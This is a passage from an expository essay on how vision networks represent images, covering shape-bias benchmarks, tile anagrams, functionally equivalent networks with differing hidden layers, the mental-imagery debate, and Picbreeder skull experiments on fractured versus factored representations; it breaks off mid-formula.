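| Reliance on phase, which largely determines where edges fall | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Range of spatial frequencies used for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The CSS was the better predictor in every case, and the differences were statistically significant. The significance tests assume that the 86 networks are independent, but ten are versions of one ResNet-50 trained against attacks of different strengths, and eight belong to the DINOv2 family. Networks trained on more data may also do better on most tests for reasons largely unrelated to shape.

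I find a result from a different group more persuasive. Vadaei and colleagues tested networks on their object-shaped openings alone, drawn in black on grey, before placing the openings in fogged mirrors. SigLIP2 named 65.1 per cent correctly and DINOv2 55.4 per cent, compared with 32.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50, 21.3 per cent for one trained on stylised pictures and 12.4 per cent for one trained adversarially. The same families lead on quite different images, and the training methods that raise shape bias again show no benefit. But the leading families' advantage is fragile, as SigLIP2 fell to 23.1 per cent on the finished composites.

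### Seams between the tiles

Doshi and colleagues conclude that only "a genuinely holistic integration of global layout" produces a high CSS. This is a stronger claim than saying that the answer depends on how the tiles are arranged, because moving the tiles also changes the local features where they meet. A four-by-four grid has 24 joins between neighbouring tiles, and a random rearrangement preserves only 1.2 of them on average. The two images therefore share the contents of their tiles, but hardly any of the small features that cross from one tile to the next. Brendel and Bethge had already observed in 2019 that it is hard to scramble an image without changing its local features, because a network's units respond to overlapping regions.

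The joins between tiles could be quite informative in these images. The diffusion model makes the tiles fit together in both arrangements, so a pointed ear might exist only where two particular tiles touch. A network could then recognise the wolf by its ear without using the layout of the whole animal.

Doshi and colleagues call this strategy "border-hacking", and offer BagNet, which ignores how its small windows are arranged, as evidence against it. The versions with windows of 9, 17 and 33 pixels passed two, one and four pairs. BagNet is a useful control because its windows overlap the seams, so it could have used them. About three quarters of all possible 33-pixel windows in a cropped image cross at least one seam. Guessing would yield four or more passes only about 1 per cent of the time, so the seams or the crop may have helped BagNet-33 a little.

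The result shows that these three networks cannot solve the task, but not that every local strategy must fail. BagNet was trained on ordinary photographs, which did not particularly favour learning features that identify an animal at a join. It is also a weaker classifier than the leading models, with an ImageNet accuracy of 61.28 per cent even for the largest windows. And it can only add up its evidence, so it cannot, for instance, discount a patch of fur because the contour beside it breaks off. SigLIP can do this sort of thing because attention allows it to compare the patches on either side of a seam, even though none of its patches contains one.

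Training a BagNet on some anagrams and testing it on others would strengthen the control. If it still failed, its unfamiliarity with joins could no longer explain the failure. If it succeeded, a high CSS would be compatible with a purely local strategy.

BagNet's failure is also no evidence against a strategy that uses relations over distances between 33 pixels and the whole image. An 80-pixel window would cover only about an eighth of the picture, but it could take in much of two neighbouring tiles, perhaps an eye and the muzzle next to it. With just nine animals to choose from, one or two such combinations might be enough to identify the right one.

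### Passing without relating the parts

A model can depend on the arrangement of tiles without relating any tile to another. For example, a model could compute evidence from each tile separately, as BagNet does from its windows, but count only the four tiles in the middle of the image. If one arrangement puts the wolf's muzzle there and the other puts the elephant's trunk there, the model names the right animal in each image. It uses the absolute position of each tile but has no information about where the parts are relative to each other.

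How often this would work depends on the images. *Diffusion-based Visual Anagram as Multi-task Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common failure in which the diffusion model generates the two concepts independently instead of using the same material for both. In a tile anagram, some tiles might then contain mostly wolf and others mostly elephant. If each animal's tiles tended to lie near the centre of its image, the middle-tiles model would do well. It would be easy to count how many pairs such a model passes, and the count would be a better baseline than chance for what a position-weighted strategy can achieve.

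Even if a network does relate the parts, recognising both images doesn't show how. It could use an outline, a full description of the parts or just two pointed ears above a muzzle. Distinguishing these would require hiding the ears, breaking the outline or moving one leg, which the anagrams don't do. Doshi and colleagues' comparisons of activations and experiments with restricted attention bear more directly on which of these a network uses.

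A similar problem arises when researchers use anagrams to study people. *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) used them to test whether an object's apparent animacy affects memory and attention when many low-level image properties are the same. In its assessment, the journal called the evidence solid but warned that "residual mid-level configural cues" might contribute to the effects. Using the same pixels in both images rules out many simple explanations, but not those that depend on how a few neighbouring pieces combine.

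Even models with the same number of passes can behave differently. SigLIP ViT-B/16 and EVA-CLIP G/14 each passed 56 pairs. At least 40 of these must be the same pairs, but each model could have passed up to 16 that the other failed.

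## Why do equal answers not fix the representation?

Even if SigLIP and EVA-CLIP had passed the same 56 anagram pairs and given the same answer to each of the 144 images, they could still disagree about another image, such as a wolf seen from behind, because the benchmark contains only a tiny fraction of the images they might receive. This is the coverage gap. Even if they agreed about every possible image, they could still reach their answers through different activations, which is the internal gap. Testing more images narrows the coverage gap but not the internal gap, because a test that records only outputs cannot distinguish networks whose outputs never differ.

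Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a stated set. Any claim of equivalence has to specify the set, since networks that are equivalent on 144 pictures may differ on another.

Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses a puzzle, originally from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, that can illustrate both gaps. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. It might return n, or it might calculate (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, since the product is zero for each of those inputs. The input 6 distinguishes the two rules, because the first gives 6 and the second gives 126. But a computer that adds 2n − n instead of n at the end of the longer calculation gives the same answer as the second rule for every input, so nobody could tell from its answers that it doubles n and then subtracts n.

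It can be hard to know which new inputs to try. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn imagines a box that sends English words in Morse code as electrical spikes. An observer who doesn't know this sees that a double spike usually comes before a single one, but that the order reverses after a certain pattern of long and short pulses. The observer could build a model that reproduces all this and still learn almost nothing about the box. The regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", and it would disappear if the box sent German or French. Researchers are in a similar position when every picture of a tench in a benchmark also shows an angler's fingers.

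### Two networks that copy their input

A network small enough to check by hand shows how activations can differ even when outputs are always the same. It takes two numbers, passes them to two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and must return the same two numbers. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so for an input x the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is y = W₂h.

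In network A, both matrices are the identity, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each layer copies its input. In network B, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and W₂ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). B's first hidden unit therefore holds the sum of the two inputs, and its second holds the second input. The output layer recovers the first input by subtracting the second hidden unit from the first.

| Input | Hidden activations in A | Hidden activations in B | Output of both |
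|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The product W₂W₁ is the identity in both networks, so they give the same output for every pair of numbers, but their hidden activations differ. The cosine between two lists of numbers is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. The cosine between the hidden activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0 in A and 1/√2, or about 0.71, in B. A researcher who looked only at the hidden layers would conclude that the two inputs are represented as unrelated in A and rather similar in B.

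The difference can be much larger. If B's first hidden unit adds ten times the second input and the output layer subtracts it, the cosine rises to 0.995. If the hidden unit subtracts ten times the second input and the output layer adds it back, the cosine is −0.995, so the same two inputs have nearly opposite representations. The outputs remain exactly right in both cases. In general, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the network's function unchanged because Q⁻¹ cancels Q.

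Training a linear probe on each network separately would not reveal the difference either, because the probe could recover both original numbers from either hidden layer without error, as each network's own output layer does. But a probe trained on A would fail on B. If B received (0, 1), its hidden activations would be (1, 1), and the probe would output (1, 1) instead of (0, 1).

### Which solutions fix the similarities

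*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives an exact formula for every pair of weight matrices that achieves the lowest possible training error in a two-layer linear network. The formula works for any training data, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers.

Most tasks allow even more freedom than copying two numbers. Some properties of the input vary in the data but are irrelevant to the answer. For example, a photograph's brightness might be irrelevant to whether it shows a wolf. A network can carry these properties into its hidden layer or leave them out. If they are mixed with relevant information there, the output layer has to cancel them, which limits how they can be mixed. Other properties never vary in the training data, so training does not determine the weights that respond to them.

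Braun and colleagues compare hidden layers using the representational similarity matrix, a table of how alike the activations are for each pair of inputs. They measure likeness by the dot product, which multiplies two lists of activations entry by entry and adds up the results. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in network A, and rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) in network B. Rotating or reflecting all the activations together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the comparison ignores such differences.

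They then distinguish four types of solution. In the table, "size" means the sum of the squares of all the entries.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Do all such solutions share one similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing else | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
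| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

Network A belongs to all four types, and network B only to the general and least-squares ones. The squared weights add up to 4 in A and 6 in B. Shrinking the hidden activations requires larger output weights, and 4 is the lowest total any network can reach on this task. Every network with that total is a rotation or reflection of A, so it has the same similarity matrix. For most tasks, the two minimum-norm types have different similarity matrices. The matrices are the same when the inputs are whitened, meaning that the input values are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

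Braun and colleagues show how much the representation can vary in a task where a network learns each item's place in a hierarchy. Each item's input is a random list of numbers, and its target output records which branches of the hierarchy it falls under. They found a general solution that performs the task as well as any other, but whose hidden activations for the items form the shape of an elephant. Its similarity matrix is highly structured, but the structure has nothing to do with the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, however, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar activations. Even there, any rotation of the activations is allowed, so individual units look arbitrary and a researcher could not work out what a given unit encodes from the similarity matrix.

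Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden layers but different functions, because changing the output layer alone can change the function. Similar hidden layers are therefore unreliable evidence of similar function unless one knows which type of solution each network has. When Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the set of least-squares solutions, the correlations between the networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably, although each network's outputs on the training data stayed the same.

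### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Separately trained networks often develop similar hidden layers that follow the structure of the task, which is puzzling if so many different hidden layers can produce the same answers. Braun and colleagues considered three advantages that layers following the task's structure might have.

Error on new data cannot distinguish A from B, because it depends only on the combined map W₂W₁, which is the same in both. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset include ones with almost arbitrary hidden layers. Robustness to input noise does not fix the hidden layer either. The extra error from such noise is proportional to the size of W₂W₁, so robust networks must be least-squares solutions, and these do not determine the similarity matrix.

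Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. Large hidden activations amplify errors in W₂, and large output weights amplify errors in W₁. If small random errors with variance σ² disturb every weight, the average squared output error for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is about 4σ² in network A and 6σ² in network B. Braun and colleagues prove that only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the error under weight noise, and these all share one similarity matrix.

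The theorem covers networks at the exact minimum, and representations can still vary noticeably in networks slightly above it. In the copying task, a network only about 15 per cent more sensitive to weight noise than A can have a cosine of 0.5 between the two hidden vectors. Evidence that a network is fairly robust would therefore only roughly constrain its similarities. Collecting this evidence also requires intervening on the network's weights, which a behavioural benchmark cannot do.

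Braun and colleagues suggest that training may favour solutions with small weights, which would explain why different networks often develop similar hidden layers. They describe this as a bias of the training method, not a general principle, and warn against assuming that networks with similar functions have similar representations.

### What changes in nonlinear networks

Vision models are nonlinear. A network such as ResNet-50 replaces negative values with zero between its layers, an operation called ReLU. If we add ReLU to the hidden layers of A and B, they still agree on all inputs without negative numbers. But for the input (1, −1), A now returns (1, 0) and B returns (0, 0). In this example, at least, the nonlinearity lets the right input reveal a difference that no input could reveal before, so an internal gap becomes a coverage gap.

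One can still change the inside of a ReLU network without affecting its outputs. For example, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Braun and colleagues applied such changes to networks with 1,024 hidden units that they had trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The changes produced a similarity matrix that no longer reflected which digits the images showed, while the outputs stayed exactly the same.

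A unit with outgoing weights of zero can represent anything, but removing it would not change the network's output. Rescaling or duplicating a unit changes how much it counts in the similarity matrix, but not which features of a digit the network detects. The simulations are therefore better evidence that similarity matrices can mislead than that ReLU networks can compute the same function from different features.

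In another simulation, Braun and colleagues adjusted a trained network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. Its labels for all the training images stayed the same. This is a far more radical change, but it meets a weaker condition, because the network had to preserve only its labels on the training set. Its underlying scores and its answers to new digits may have changed. The simulation clearly shows how little we can infer about a hidden layer from a perfect match on a fixed set of images.

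The effects of noise resembled those in linear networks. Braun and colleagues trained networks from eight random starting points and compared each with its altered versions. With almost no noise, all versions had the same test error. Weight noise harmed the rescaled, duplicated and padded versions more than the originals, although it harmed the duplicated versions less because errors in the two copies partly averaged out. Input noise harmed only networks whose weights had been changed for input patterns that never occur in the training data, because those networks were equivalent to the originals on the digits but not on all inputs.

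Nobody has completely described the equivalent solutions for nonlinear networks, even those with two layers, so these comparisons do not establish that robustness to weight noise fixes the similarity matrix of a ReLU network. An equivalent network may also exist without training ever finding it. The next section describes two networks that draw the same skull, which provide some evidence on whether training finds such networks.

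### Pictures, descriptions and behaviour

Psychologists faced the same problem with people in the 1970s. They disagreed about whether a mental image is stored like a picture, as an array of points, or as propositions, abstract descriptions such as "the knight attacks the king". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, concluded that psychologists could not tell from behaviour which view was right. A theory of representation predicts behaviour only when combined with a theory of the processes that use the representation, so experiments can test only the combination. A theory with a different representation can make the same predictions if its processes compensate for the difference.

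Anderson described a theory in terms of three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into an internal state, transformation (T) turns one internal state into another, and decoding (D) turns a state into a response. Suppose the states of a rival theory correspond one to one with those of the original, through a mapping f that is computable in both directions. The rival will produce the same behaviour if its processes are

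E* = f∘E, T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹ and D* = D∘f⁻¹,

where ∘ means that the process on the right comes first. Each transformation converts the rival's state into the original form, does what the original would have done and converts the result back. Every f is followed by an f⁻¹, so the responses come out the same. This is the same construction as in the linear networks, with W₁ as the encoding, W₂ as the decoding and Q as the mapping f.

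A rival theory can be less clumsy than this recipe suggests. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer the further a letter was from upright, as though they were turning a picture in their heads. A picture theory might represent the letter R as a grid of ones and zeros, rotate the grid a little at a time until it is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. Anderson's alternative lists the letter's line segments, their lengths, the angles between them and the direction of the letter's axis. If a process changes the recorded direction a little at a time, it takes as many steps as the rotation, so the theory predicts the same delays.

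Anderson used similar reasoning about an experiment on shape recognition. Cooper and Peter Podgorny found that people recognised polygons with 24 points as quickly as those with 6, and made no more errors. This seemed to show that people compare the whole shape at once, without losing detail. Anderson pointed out that Cooper and Podgorny had moved more points to make the incorrect alternatives for the complex polygons. Someone who remembered a smaller share of a complex polygon's points could therefore still notice the change. As a control, he suggested moving the same number of points by the same amount in every polygon.

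On this account, behaviour can still show which distinctions a system keeps, though not the form in which it keeps them. The mapping f exists only if the rival preserves every distinction between the original's states. A representation that stored an R and its mirror image identically could not reproduce people's answers, whatever processes followed. Similarly, if a network discards the order of an anagram's tiles, no later processing can recover it. Anderson also noted that evidence against a theory is evidence against all its equivalents.

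### Weak and strong equivalence

Two critics challenged Anderson, who answered them in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions, and that differences in representation can qualitatively affect performance. One of the five fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. A picture and a brief description of it would violate this assumption, since many pictures fit the same description. The objection reduces the number of rival theories that behavioural tests cannot distinguish, but it does not apply where an invertible mapping exists, as it does between networks A and B.

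Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, objects to treating theories as equal just because they predict the same behaviour. He imagines two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. One calculates the response time from an equation, while in the other the time depends on how many operations the process performs. He thinks psychologists would rightly prefer the second, because it explains the delay. They would treat response time as evidence of how much computation took place, not just as another output to match.

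He calls two theories weakly equivalent if they specify different mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour. Strong equivalence requires the mechanisms to match as well. Buller defines two procedures as strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and the corresponding states occur in the same order. The computer that adds n and the one that adds 2n − n are only weakly equivalent, because they pass through different sequences of states.

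However, this definition does not separate A from B. Each hidden state of A corresponds to exactly one hidden state of B, and the steps match, so the two are strongly equivalent even though their similarity matrices differ. A recurrent network, which applies one layer repeatedly, is also strongly equivalent to a feed-forward network that has a separate copy of that layer for each step. So are Anderson's rival theories. He welcomed this point and agreed with people who felt that the distinction between such closely matched systems was almost meaningless.

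In *Computation and cognition* (1980), Pylyshyn argued for a stricter standard that requires independent evidence about the mind's functional architecture, meaning its fixed basic operations. Once that architecture is settled, a theorist can no longer assume whatever fast conversions would make a rival representation match people's response times. Pylyshyn proposed that a basic operation should not change with a person's beliefs or goals, which can be tested.

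When people imagine a map they have memorised, they take longer to "see" places that are further from the one they have just inspected. Many researchers took this as evidence that mental images have spatial extent. Pylyshyn describes an experiment in which people imagined a light going out in one place and coming on in another, and distance no longer affected how long they took. The delay evidently depended on what people thought they were supposed to imagine. The new condition separated explanations that had fitted the earlier results equally well, so part of what had looked like an internal gap was a coverage gap.

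Choosing the simplest of the remaining theories is risky. Buller cites an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people saw up to six digits and then said whether a particular digit had been among them. Their response times increased with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position. They seemed to search the entire list even after finding the digit, although stopping early would have been more efficient. Buller also argues that response times can favour one computational theory over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. He therefore thinks researchers have to study the procedures and the brain processes together.

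Response times are even less useful with an ordinary ResNet-50 or ViT-Base, which performs the same sequence of operations on every image of a given size, however hard the wolf is to recognise. But Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological data. He thought such data were unlikely to become available because neuroscientists were far from observing mental images or propositions directly. With an artificial network, researchers can record every activation and change any weight.

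## How different can trained networks be inside when their outputs match?

Braun and colleagues deliberately gave trained networks strange hidden layers, so their results don't show whether ordinary training ever produces them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that draw the same skull, one from a website where visitors bred pictures and the other from standard training.

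### Two ways to draw a skull

Each network colours one pixel at a time. It receives the pixel's horizontal position x and vertical position y, both between −1 and 1, together with its distance from the centre and a constant. It returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every position produces the whole picture, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour within the frame. Nobody could collect such a record for an image classifier. Each hidden unit also has one activation per position, so researchers can draw its activations as a picture too.

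The units apply various functions, including sines and a bell curve, 2e^(−x²) − 1. The bell curve is useful for drawing symmetric objects because its output doesn't depend on the sign of x. It is about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so if later units receive x only through this unit, their outputs will be symmetric about x = 0.

The original skull evolved on Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time and let them pick one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then made the next 15 pictures by combining the parents' networks and mutating them, which could change weights or add units and connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. Nobody set the skull as a goal. Its ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th iterations and resembled a face before they resembled a skull.

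Kumar and colleagues then tried to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They kept the evolved wiring but randomised the weights, and all three attempts got stuck. Evolved networks have irregular connections, some of which skip several layers, so the team converted the network into an ordinary layered one, in which each layer feeds only the next. Where a unit in layer 2 had fed one in layer 7, for example, they added units in the layers between to copy its value unchanged, so the conversion did not alter the computation.

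They gave a network with this layered architecture random starting weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull at all 65,536 positions of a 256-by-256 grid. This time it succeeded, and they call the two pictures effectively identical. The evolved and retrained networks are only approximately functionally equivalent, and only within the frame. Their outputs would probably diverge beyond it. But the evolved network's weights are one possible setting of the same architecture, so gradient descent could in principle have found them.

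### Hidden units and weight sweeps

In the evolved network, the units' activation pictures become symmetric in the early layers and mostly stay that way. Some units show the skull's overall shape, and others show its eyes, nose or mouth. Only 24 of the pictures are distinct, and the rest are copies that carry values forward. In the retrained network, the pictures are irregular and patchy, with fine detail that the skull lacks. Their left and right sides do not match until the output layer.

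Kumar and colleagues also swept individual weights, changing one at a time through a range of values and redrawing the picture at each value. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. In the retrained network, the sweeps distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry.

Networks that draw the same picture can respond differently to a change in one weight. Suppose one network brightens both eyes through a single unit with an outgoing weight of 3, while another has a separate unit for each eye, each with an outgoing weight of 3. They draw the same picture, but raising one of these weights to 4 brightens both eyes in the first network and only one eye in the second.

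Kumar and colleagues say the retrained network has a fractured entangled representation (FER), which encodes a single regularity several times and mixes unrelated properties. The evolved network comes close to a unified factored representation (UFR), which encodes each regularity once and allows each to be varied separately. A network can be fractured without being entangled, for example if it has separate units for the two eyes and those units affect nothing else.

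Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results. A network trained by gradient descent to draw a butterfly showed fracture, encoding the left and right wings separately. In the evolved network for an apple, one weight swung the stem around the top of the fruit. In the retrained network, the stem was entangled with the apple's size, so weights that changed the size also changed the stem.

These judgements are made by eye, and the definitions give no threshold for calling a representation fractured or entangled. The wink, a borderline case, breaks the skull's symmetry, but Kumar and colleagues count it as orderly because most of the symmetry survives and people recognise the change.

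### Symmetry spread across several units

A layer can encode something in a combination of units even if no single unit encodes it. Let s be a symmetric pattern and a be one that changes sign between left and right. If one unit holds s + a and another holds s − a, both units' activations look lopsided, but their sum is symmetric. The retrained skull network might therefore look disorderly only because Kumar and colleagues examined its units one at a time. They might have chosen the wrong basis, which is the set of directions used to describe a layer's activations.

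One of their two replies uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the example with two units, it would recover s and a as long as one varied more than the other. In the retrained skull network, it made the pictures slightly more orderly, but they still looked nothing like those in the evolved network. The method may not find meaningful directions when a layer mixes many correlated patterns. A more direct approach would be to search each layer for the most nearly symmetric combination of units. A nearly symmetric combination almost certainly exists in the last hidden layer, because the output layer produces a nearly symmetric skull from weighted sums of those units. The search would be useful for finding how early such a combination appears.

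In their other reply, Kumar and colleagues changed a column of a weight matrix along a random direction, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after randomly rotating the activations. The evolved network still changed in recognisable ways while remaining symmetric, and the retrained one still became distorted. This is better evidence because it does not depend on finding the right basis. But if a layer had a few orderly directions among many disorderly ones, random sweeps would rarely follow the orderly ones. The test therefore shows that a typical change to the retrained network breaks the symmetry, but it does not rule out changes that preserve it.

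*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how a network can represent several independent parts of a situation in separate sets of directions at right angles to one another. Ten parts with three dimensions each would need 20 dimensions, compared with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, for a representation of every combination. The smaller representation would still be factored if every unit responded to all ten parts, which is a further reason to look beyond single units.

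*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) defines FER without reference to units, as a gap between observation and intervention in which two representations have equivalent observed outputs but respond differently when someone intervenes. This fits the weight sweeps well. But the difference alone does not show which network is fractured, or whether either is. The two input-copying networks from the previous section would also respond differently to a change in a hidden unit, though both are simple and orderly.

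### What three pictures can establish

Kumar and colleagues chose the sweeps shown in their paper. They say they tried to show both kinds of network at their best while keeping the examples representative of most sweeps. They also released the full set for anyone to check, but a count would be more convincing than examples.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, propose a score based on disturbing each nonzero weight in turn. After each change, they ask a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, whether the network's picture still shows a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it answers yes. They used this score to compare ways of pruning, or removing parts of, networks trained by gradient descent. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple. Their own method,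 which repeatedly removes units with nearly duplicate activation pictures and retrains the rest, always scored above 0.

This score measures robustness more directly than organisation. A weight counts as a success if it has no effect on the picture, but also if it turns a symmetric skull into a lopsided one. The score also doesn't distinguish a weight that changes only the mouth from one that changes the mouth and eyes together.

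Other results from Do and colleagues suggest that gradient descent only partly explains the retrained skull. The evolved network has sparse connections, while the retrained one started with a weight on every connection between neighbouring layers. When Do and colleagues kept the sparse wiring and trained the remaining weights with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, many hidden units became symmetric. The result was fragile and fell short of the evolved network, but it shows that wiring matters. Depth also mattered with their pruning method, as the score peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and dropped quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

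The evolved networks also had an advantage in the weight sweeps. Picbreeder made new pictures partly by mutating weights, so visitors saw the effects of such changes in every generation. A network whose mutations tended to produce appealing pictures had a better chance of leaving descendants. Visitors had therefore indirectly selected the skull's ancestors for how they responded to weight changes, which is what the sweeps test, whereas gradient descent optimised only the retrained network's output. The difference between the networks is still real, but its size is less surprising.

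It is unclear how much the visitors contributed. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people selecting images along the way. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that a fixed target can encourage disorder even without gradient descent. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people, but it aimed to recreate the original site's conditions, not the quality of its networks' representations.

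A larger worry is that drawing one picture is very unlike recognising objects. The training data include every position in the frame, so learning a rule that works on new inputs has no benefit. An image classifier, however, has to label photographs it has never seen. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 also applies the same filters on the left and right of an image, so its architecture guarantees some of the reuse that the retrained skull network lacks. Kumar and colleagues did check whether the erratic fine patterns inside their networks came from an unusual mixture of unit types. Networks with only standard ReLU units still produced such patterns, which cancelled out by the output.

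They suggest that a network trained on many skulls might eventually encode symmetry once for all of them. Do and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained one network on three pictures, and the organised features that their pruning method had produced for single pictures disappeared. But three different pictures have less in common than a thousand skulls, so this is weak evidence against the suggestion. The skull experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a very different network with nearly the same outputs, but it cannot show how common this is among vision models.

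### Does the difference have consequences?

If someone only wants one particular image of a skull and the network gets every pixel right, the inside of the network does not matter. Kumar and colleagues argue that it does matter when the network has to learn something new or produce variations on what it has learned. In an interview published as The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Kenneth Stanley, one of the four researchers, gives the example of learning a new class of faces. He says a learner that had not learned that faces are symmetric could still do it, but less efficiently.

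The skull experiment does not measure this drawback, but Kumar and colleagues offer examples from larger models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese every time. The researchers take this as evidence that it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but by their own argument, correct answers do not show that it had a single procedure. GPT-3's errors do not establish that it had several either, because a model with one procedure for addition could still fail to apply it to the question about birds.

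Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested the consequences more directly by training networks to have more regular activations. Stanley and Joel Lehman, another of the skull researchers, also worked on this experiment. It adds a second network, a unified factored organizer (UFO), which compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. In one version for the butterfly, the organizer compresses each hidden unit's activation picture from 65,536 numbers to two. The main network minimises

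total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets how much regularity counts. Before compression, Sheppard and colleagues rescale each unit's activations to the same mean and variance, so the main network cannot reduce the reconstruction error just by making its activations smaller. The organizer learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to reproduce the irregular ones, and the main network would have less reason to change them.

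Ordinary training again produced irregular activation pictures for the butterfly. The successful networks with an organizer had more symmetric pictures, and many of their units showed the butterfly's main shape. The results varied with the random starting weights, and these successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of them also had many units that encoded the same thing, which is a sign of fracture, so it was more regular but not clearly more unified.

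Sheppard and colleagues used division modulo 97 for a quantitative test. Here, x/y is the whole number z from 0 to 96 for which z × y leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. In a typical run without an organizer, it solved at least 99 per cent of the training problems within 1,000 steps, but almost none of the others for tens of thousands of steps. At about step 79,000, it could solve those too. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

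The table gives the median number of steps, over eight runs, that the transformer took to solve 99 per cent of the unseen problems. All runs used weight decay, which penalises large weights and is known to speed up grokking. With weight decay alone, the median was 98,000 steps.

| What the organizer compresses | Learns from the best-reconstructed activations | Learns from all activations | Keeps its random weights |
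|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit across many problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight across many problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only one run succeeded |
| A layer's hidden units for one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

The best organizer reduced the number of steps by a factor of 12. Without weight decay, the reduction was larger, from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs with that organizer never succeeded.

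This is good evidence that changing a network's activations during training can greatly affect how soon it generalises, but weaker evidence that FER had been delaying generalisation in the transformer. In two of the four versions, an organizer with fixed random weights still more than halved the number of steps, so part of the benefit may come from almost any pressure towards simpler activations. The largest improvements came from compressing attention, which the butterfly networks do not have. Compressing hidden units, as in the butterfly experiment, helped by a factor of only two or three. The comparison also counts only the transformer's training steps and leaves out the organizer's training.

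Halfway through an ordinary run, the transformer answered the training problems almost perfectly, but a test on the other half of the problems would have immediately exposed its failure there. The difference was visible in behaviour, and a test could miss it only by leaving those problems out. The skull networks, in contrast, produce matching outputs everywhere within the image frame and differ there only internally.

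### From two to three in 46 image encoders

Evidence about larger networks is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues mention Nick Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural networks are already clean*, which they say suggests that representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought. They also point to orderly structures that researchers have found in language models for counting, colours and days of the week. A full inspection like that of the skull networks is impractical for an image classifier.

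In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) study 46 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They ask whether the embedding moves in the same direction in every kind of image when the number shown changes from two to three. They used handwritten digits, raised fingers, drawn dots and computer-generated scenes of simple objects such as spheres, with 100 images of each number in each kind.

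Ideally, each pair of images would differ only in number. Real images of two and three also differ in other ways, so Sonthalia and colleagues matched them to make the total distance between paired embeddings as small as possible. Subtracting the embedding for two from the embedding for three gives a displacement, Δ. The average displacement for one kind of image, S, is that kind's direction, v(S). They then measure how well this direction fits another kind, S′:

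DC(S, S′) = (1/n) Σ cos(Δₜ, v(S)),

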